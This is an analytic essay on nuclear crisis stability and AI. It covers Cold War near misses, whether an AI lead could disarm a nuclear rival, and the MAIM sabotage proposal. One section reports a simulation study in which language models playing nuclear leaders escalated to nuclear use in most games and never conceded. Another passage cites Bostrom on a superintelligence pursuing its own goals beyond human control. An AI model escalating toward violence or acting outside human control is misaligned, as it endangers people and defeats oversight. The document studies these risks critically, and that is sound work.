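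Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control everything that happened. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval. The same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace in the far northeast, and Khrushchev told Kennedy that Soviet forces could have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

That evening, American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, later said that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him. Other submarine officers have doubted this version. Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain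 could have mistaken this for an attack. In both accounts, officers who could not reach Moscow had a nuclear weapon and some reason to think they were under attack.

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the odds that the Soviets "would go all the way to war" at between one in three and even, according to a 1965 biography by his aide Theodore Sorensen. The remark is often quoted as an estimate of the odds of nuclear war, but Kennedy may not have meant nuclear war specifically. McGeorge Bundy, who attended the same meetings, later put the risk of a nuclear exchange at no more than about one in a hundred. Neither man had a method for calculating the odds, and the wide gap between the estimates of two well-informed people suggests that nobody knew them.

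### Three false alarms

Warning systems on both sides later reported attacks that were not happening:

| Date | What went wrong | First reaction | What ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data simulating a large Soviet attack entered the live American warning system. | Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him. | Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing. This took about six minutes. |
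| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip put false missile counts into messages to American command posts. | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. | The counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites apparently mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. | The alarm sounded at a command centre near Moscow. | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, quickly judged it false. |

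Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote in a memoir that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told by phone that 2,200 missiles were incoming. He was about to telephone Carter when another call told him it was a false alarm. Writers often date this story to November 1979, but that alarm came during the working day in Washington, so the calls were probably made in June 1980.

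Accounts of Petrov's decision also differ. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, in The Conversation, says he broke the rules by not telling his superiors, and so prevented a panicked retaliation. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) reports that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement straight away. If Miles is right, Petrov was not the last barrier to war, because his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm, and they were ready to doubt an expensive system that was only about a year old.

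All three alarms came when officers had little other reason to expect an attack that day. How seriously to take a warning depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand and never misses a real attack. If officers put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about 1 percent. If a crisis has already raised their estimate to 1 percent, the same alarm raises it to about 91 percent.

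A second, independent system can make up for much of this. If it would miss only one real attack in a hundred and it shows nothing, the chance that an attack is under way falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. At that level, even the government with exposed forces in the earlier example would wait, since its threshold for striking first is 19 percent. But checking takes time, which is scarce under launch on warning. The three alarms that ended peacefully in ordinary weeks are therefore only weak evidence about what would happen during something like the Cuban crisis.

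### The war scare of 1983

In 1983 an alarm and a crisis came closer to coinciding. In March President Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against ballistic missiles. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Late in the year the United States was due to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory.

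Soviet intelligence developed RYaN, a project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Its proposed warning signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections to safety.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which command posts rehearsed the decisions and orders for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. He later became convinced that the two sides had narrowly avoided war, and his letter about it led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate.

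The board's secret 1990 report, which the National Security Archive (2015) obtained after a 12-year effort, concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". The board thought that some Soviet leaders really believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead it to attack, and that reports from RYaN reinforced their fear. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* reports that the board commended Perroots for avoiding escalation. The board was more cautious than many later retellings, saying that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a disguised attack and that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

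Miles used archives from the Soviet Union's former allies and interviews with Soviet officials, and found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first during Able Archer, NATO's November 1983 exercise. RYaN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, could hardly have convinced them that one was coming, because it was still a research project. Its 292 indicators were not settled until 1986, and Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered it a waste of time. East German officers knew the exercise's scenario in advance and had an informant at NATO headquarters. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Soviet Politburo discussed domestic matters.

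The timing of the Soviet alert also counts against the idea that war was close. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* repeats the board's evidence that Soviet forces everywhere raised their readiness. But Sergei Akhromeev, then first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, denied that there had been a general alert.

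Miles traces most of the alarming accounts to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no researcher has found it. Many later accounts cite him or one another, so their number makes the case look stronger than it is.

Miles's case has gaps too. Much of the KGB archive is still closed, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, so the Politburo's agenda might not show everything that worried him. But a serious plan to strike first would have involved many officials, and Miles has testimony from several who should have known about it. The board was probably right that Soviet leaders were afraid, but the evidence that they nearly attacked during Able Archer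 is weak.

### Fear of losing the power to retaliate

Soviet leaders seem to have been more afraid of what the United States would be able to do later than of an immediate attack. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

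Miles describes how Soviet planners feared the Strategic Defense Initiative could be used with a first strike. Accurate new American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, would destroy most Soviet weapons, and the planned missile defences would stop the rest. But the Soviet Union could still retaliate in 1983, and Reagan guessed that the defences could take 20 years or more to develop.

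In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long use Soviet and East European evidence to argue that Soviet leaders did not regard mutual assured destruction as permanent. They argue that the leaders widely feared American progress in accuracy, submarine tracking and attacks on command systems might one day leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate, and spent heavily to prevent it. If Green and Long are right, this fear helps explain Perimeter and the Soviet mobile missiles.

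The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that large arsenals on both sides make further competition pointless. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green's book examines why both superpowers nevertheless kept competing between 1969 and 1979. Soviet suspicion of American aims had some basis. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability in arms talks to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour, and that the START treaty of 1991 reflected the American view rather than a compromise.

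The Soviet Union feared decline for years without starting a preventive war. One reason, according to the model of preventive war, is that attacking would have brought immediate destruction, while the loss of the Soviet deterrent was uncertain and distant. Soviet leaders could also build more missiles or negotiate, and they did both. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent within months would have fewer alternatives.

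### Luck or robust deterrence?

The record of these episodes is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it might seem. People often cite them as proof that the world survived by luck, while others reply that every alarm ended peacefully because the safeguards worked and nobody wanted war.

Suppose there have been ten serious crises or alarms, none of which led to nuclear war. If each carried a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all ten was 99 percent. If each carried a 10 percent chance, it was about 35 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put about 74 percent on the lower risk and 26 percent on the higher one.

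There is also a selection problem. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone who might later study these episodes, anyone who studied them would find that all ten ended peacefully, however dangerous they were. Some philosophers conclude that such a record could not be evidence of safety, though others disagree. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could study the record, so the problem is less severe than in this extreme case, but it is still a reason to assign the safer possibility a probability somewhat below 74 percent.

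The list of near misses is unreliable. Secrecy hides some episodes, and later accounts exaggerate others, as Miles thinks happened with Able Archer. Some episodes also came much closer to war than others. An alarm that officers dismissed at the first check may have had to pass three more before it could lead to war. If each of those three checks has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But in a crisis the same fear might affect every official involved, and the chance could be much closer to one in ten.

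Deterrence seems to have worked best when national leaders had time to choose. Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from war, which fits Reiter's finding that leaders rarely attack preemptively. Luck mattered more in what they did not control, such as the mood aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 and the timing of the worst computer faults, which came in 1979 and 1980 rather than in October 1962. These cases give little reason to expect that an accident during a crisis would end well.

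### Language models in simulated crises

Because real nuclear crises are rare, some researchers simulate them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

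On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

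Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games (20 of 21). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but that is the share of games, not of decisions. The figure may also be too high, because Payne counts every action ranked at or above limited nuclear use, including two that are only threats to attack cities.

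Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made a lesser action more severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne suggests that its training made it restrained until defeat looked certain. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

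The rules of the game gave the models reasons to escalate. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after either side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. The game counted mutual destruction only if both sides launched full nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. The models therefore did not face the assured second strike that is supposed to deter real governments.

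The instructions pushed in the same direction. In the first-strike scenario, each model read that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the side striking first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In the terms used earlier, *a* is low and *b* and *p* are both high, so attacking is the expected choice. Even then, Claude once recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive steps for an attack and chose to de-escalate. Payne also finds preventive reasoning in every game about a rising power, but at least some of it repeated the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again.

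The study did not have people play the same game, so it cannot show how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers likewise notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep such decisions under human control, and that political leaders are unlikely to give up this power. It predicts that AI will add to the danger less directly, by making rivals harder to assess and by guiding weapons that could cut decision time to less than ten minutes.

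## Whether a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that threat and could dictate terms to everyone else.

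A small lead in AI would produce a strategic monopoly only if four things happened:

- AI-driven research turned the small lead into a large one;
- the leader built working weapons before its rivals caught up, stole the work or adapted;
- those weapons defeated almost every means of retaliation;
- the leader trusted them enough to act.

If each of the four steps had a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 66 percent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

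### How long leads in AI last

A company's lead in AI can be very short. On a capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 16 days later. Each new record was about two points higher than the last, so some of these changes in the lead may reflect measurement error.

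The American lead over China has lasted longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Other measures make the two countries look closer. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which calls the gap "effectively closed" and puts the American lead in March at 2.7 percent. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. But a percentage difference in scores does not show how long the trailing side would need to catch up, and a high ranking may not last. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third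 in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

Cyber skills matter most for attacks on command systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for China's GLM-5.3.

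The gap may now be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese one 47, though the index's method had recently changed. It suggested that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against copying could widen the gap to nine months.

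On most of this evidence, the American lead in AI is several months. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and did not disarm the Soviet Union, so a lead of months would have to give a much larger advantage than it does now to disarm a nuclear rival.

### Would AI-driven research widen the lead?

Bostrom thought that whether one project could get far enough ahead to disarm a rival depended mainly on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change took days or weeks, the first project would probably complete it before any rival had started. If it took decades, several projects could go through it at the same time.

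A follower could stay seven months behind in time and still fall much further behind in ability. Suppose that AI systems multiply the speed of research once they are good enough, and that the follower reaches this point later than the leader. By then the leader will have added the following amount of progress, measured in months of research at the old pace:

| Increase in research speed | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
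|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 3 times | 12 | 21 | 42 |
| 10 times | 40 | 70 | 140 |

Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI keeps scaling. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the usual pace.

AI progress has sped up, but it is hard to tell how much AI itself has contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem before answering, and developers focused more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. These developments are a plausible explanation for the speedup that does not involve AI doing the research.

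Since September 2024, the Epoch AI index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. AI could already be making research much faster without the line curving upwards, because each new point may be harder to gain and help from AI may be what keeps the pace steady. Rendall and colleagues think the role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress.

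A shortage of computing power could also keep followers behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. If AI systems did most of the research, a company with ten times the computing power could run about ten times as many of them.

### From a lead to working weapons

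A country that is behind in AI may be able to copy advances it could not make itself. In September 2026 three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on this. Spies could also steal a model outright. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, though a thief would still need the chips to run the model.

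The leader also has to build what its AI designs. In his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree about costs and priorities. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and a country's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it.

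Slow procurement hurts the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on America's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI sped up an adversary's research enough, the United States might be unable to fix one weakness before the adversary found another.

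Whether a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival depends on how fast each side moves compared with the other. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote a Foreign Affairs article on AI and nuclear deterrence, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Winter-Levy warned of dangerous "windows of vulnerability" if AI gives one state new capabilities faster than others can respond.

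He also distinguished advances that a rival can see from those it can't. Filling the ocean with sensors, or building a huge missile defence, would take years and attract attention. But the United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If AI suddenly made sense of that material, American targeting could improve without any new construction to warn Russia or China. This seems the most likely way for a lead of months to matter, though the attacker would be limited to the sensors and weapons it already had.

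Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the leader in AI could afford to build enormous new systems to disarm a rival. In his view, disarming a major power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold. A rival without such AI would then have to spend more on each new missile or submarine than the leader would spend to counter it.

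Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. They could still fall to a tenth, but only if AI also removed at least two-thirds of the cost of production, which includes materials and manual work. Pimpale expects AI to remove some of that cost, since production also involves engineers and many components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. He also expects larger savings on military products.

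### Finding every submarine and mobile launcher

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Finding them this way is hard because the oceans are vast and noisy and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because they fail to detect each other.

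AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, and then follow them by steering underwater drones. Pimpale also proposes searching from space. Satellite radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine under some conditions. Laser sensors might find even a stationary one within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would locate submarines only temporarily, so the attacker would still need drones to keep track of them.

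The defender can make the search for its submarines harder at every stage. It can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines underwater, or send out drones that imitate them. Commanders could choose routes by tossing a coin, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information it is unlikely to have. Fearon mentions the suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies, if they could no longer hide in the oceans. The attacker has little room for error, because a single submarine it missed could carry as many as 200 warheads.

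Mobile launchers are probably more exposed to AI, because AI is already good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find a truck in a large set of images. China displays its launchers in parades, which gives an attacker pictures for training a system. Crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites can take images in both conditions.

The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it drives away. A launcher that can travel in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres half an hour after it was last seen. After ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, which is why Winter-Levy regards faster trucks as a useful low-tech defence. A warhead that could change course in flight would remove much of this advantage.

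Defenders can also cover roads with netting, build decoys, or attack satellites in a crisis. If an attacker cannot tell a country's 100 launchers from its 900 decoys, it needs at least 1,000 accurate shots to be sure of destroying every launcher. AI may get better at recognising decoys, but it can also help design them. According to the Modern War Institute essay, any decisive lead in this contest is therefore likely to be brief and hard to measure.

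### Stopping the missiles or the orders

Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence is a losing investment until AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and cheap decoys could give the missile the cost advantage again.

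Fearon expects threatened states to find ways around a good defence. They could use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones that attack ports, or small bombs smuggled into enemy cities before a war. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. These alternatives might preserve deterrence, but hidden bombs in foreign cities would be frightening for other reasons.

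An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Physical attack would be difficult, since some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons could be vulnerable to hacking. The American network for nuclear warning, command and communication is made up of more than 250 systems.

Fearon proposes isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. Isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection. But an attacker could probably disable a command system only temporarily, so it would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

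Blocking a rival's launch orders could even trigger retaliation. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system so that it could retaliate even if an attack cut off its leaders from their nuclear forces.

Fearon concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he complains that debate becomes impossible if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise include "unknown unknowns" among their possible superweapons. Their point is a fair reason not to rule out a strategic monopoly, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

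Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case, judging by the disarming methods that anyone can now describe. Their case is strongest for large, varied arsenals whose owners have time to adapt, and weaker for small ones.

### Would the leader trust the result?

A government can test individual sensors and missiles, but it can't rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Fearon argues that such an attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chance of success. If 1,000 independent steps all had to work and each was 99.99 percent reliable, the attack would still fail about one time in ten. Backup weapons would improve those odds, but a shared fault or a successful deception could make them much worse.

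Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches on that basis. Even a few surviving warheads would be disastrous. China would also have been trying to feed the system false data, and the president might reasonably wonder whether the system was trustworthy.

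The state leading in AI might hope to win by threats alone. Pimpale thinks a state able to carry out a disarming strike would have enormous leverage even if it never struck. But its rival would have to believe it could carry out the strike, and a demonstration could destroy that ability. If the United States showed that it could follow a Chinese submarine, for example, China would learn that it had to change the submarine's route or fix the weakness.

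Technological superiority doesn't always bring political control, and Winter-Levy cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan as examples. Bostrom thought that caution and internal disagreement might stop a human government from using a decisive advantage, but that a superintelligence acting on its own goals might not be restrained by either. If so, the danger would come from a loss of human control, and the country that built the system could be among its victims.

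Lieber and Press suggested that moral restraint might also weaken if leaders expected fewer civilian deaths. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike with very accurate, low-yield warheads might kill only tens of thousands, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. The lower toll could matter a great deal, but mainly to a leader who did not fear retaliation.

### Acting on a belief that may be false

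A state could start a war to prevent its rival from gaining a strategic monopoly through AI, even if such a monopoly was never possible. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can really do. Patell and Guest suggest that a state might accept a risk of nuclear war if it thought the alternative was losing its sovereignty. Tan's model assumes the strongest version of this belief, that the loser of an AGI race has no credible second strike.

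A state that fears its rival's lead might also take steps short of attack, such as building more missiles, relying more on launch on warning, or giving AI a larger role in its nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect how much risk states will take when they integrate AI into these forces. A false belief about AI could therefore contribute to an accident.

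To see a reason to attack, the rival would have to believe all of the following:

- the leader's AI will produce a way to escape retaliation;
- the rival's own countermeasures will come too late;
- the leader will use its advantage to destroy or dominate the rival;
- attacking now will prevent this, or at least make it much less likely;
- the harm from attacking will be smaller than the harm it prevents.

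Suppose the rival puts an even chance on each of the first three beliefs, given the ones before it, and would lose 1,000 if they all came true. Its expected loss from waiting is then 125, and an attack that halved the danger would reduce that loss by about 62. If sabotage had this effect but carried a 5 percent chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 1,000, the expected loss from war would be 50, so the sabotage looks worthwhile. An attack that was certain to bring nuclear retaliation, in which the rival would lose 900, does not look worthwhile even if the rival is sure of the first three beliefs, because halving the danger would then save only 500.

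Pimpale argues that interference works only if it comes early, before the leader has trained the decisive systems. But the evidence is weakest then. Aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior American officials still doubted it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, anything similar is unlikely to reveal the arrival of superintelligence. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, but if it acted early, it might attack a project that would never have threatened its deterrent.

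## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI has options short of war. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed close to achieving dominance, to deter each other from seeking it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

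Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because a controlled system could let the rival dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled one may endanger every country. They therefore expect states to act against the project before it succeeds. Since they also think that large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, they claim that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, even though no treaty created it.

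The possible responses range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on an escalation ladder, an understood order of responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend that states:

- learn to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial AI;
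- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people;
- prepare means of sabotage that do not require physical attack;
- let rivals verify what large computing centres are doing, eventually with AI-assisted inspections.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that states should also avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. MAIM would keep each side's AI projects exposed, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences kept their cities exposed.

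### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name suggests a close parallel with mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Stops or delays the project |
| What stays vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
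| When the response must come | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How long the arrangement has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can agree on something more secure |

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear balance was stable because neither side could successfully strike first, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear trigger and near-certain retaliation. They think MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

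Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics judge MAIM as if it relied on retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison of methods is fair, but unlike Iran, China or Russia could respond to an attack by destroying American cities.

A threat to stop a project also deters less than a threat to destroy a country. Suppose a bid for superintelligence costs 10 and brings a prize worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage only stops the project, the bid is still worth making unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If the response also brought a loss of 1,000, as nuclear retaliation might, a chance of about 8 percent would deter the bid.

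*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes much the same objection without the numbers. A state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway, so it may as well try. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, also thinks sabotage would do too little damage to deter a determined racer.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would lose more than this suggests. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. If protection added 40 to the cost in the example, a 50 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the bid. But effective protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

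### Seeing a dangerous project in time

MAIM requires each side to notice a dangerous project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) regards this requirement as MAIM's most serious weakness. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with R1, a model it had built for much less than American frontier models cost.

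The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that AGI development happens in commercial clouds, which makes it much harder to monitor than nuclear work.

Spying could fill some of the gaps, but not equally for both sides. Arnold thinks lax security makes American laboratories easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. A spy who checks how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can also steal its research, so the victim may reasonably treat monitoring as theft. Either state might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

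Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They also expect intelligence agencies to watch rival projects, since that is their job. These are good reasons to think a rival would notice a large project, but weaker reasons to think it could tell what the project was doing, because the same data centre can train a dangerous system or serve ordinary customers.

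The second problem could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose 5 percent of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 1 percent, that figure would rise to about 81 percent.

Mistakes like these also take away the reassurance that deterrence needs. A government that thinks its ordinary data centres may be sabotaged anyway has less reason to avoid dangerous research.

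### Where is the line?

Even a state that could see everything in a rival's AI project would have to decide when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI may approach superintelligence through many small advances. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because each advance may look too small to justify a confrontation.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation without human help, and distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people.

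The distinction is clear at the extremes but could be hard to apply in between. If AI did 80 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 90 percent the next and 98 percent the year after, an outsider might struggle to tell when the remaining people had stopped mattering. The laboratory could also keep a few people in the process who approve almost everything.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a line but deny that deterrence needs an exact one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words like "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. If talks failed to make the line clear, mild sabotage could show a rival that it had crossed the line.

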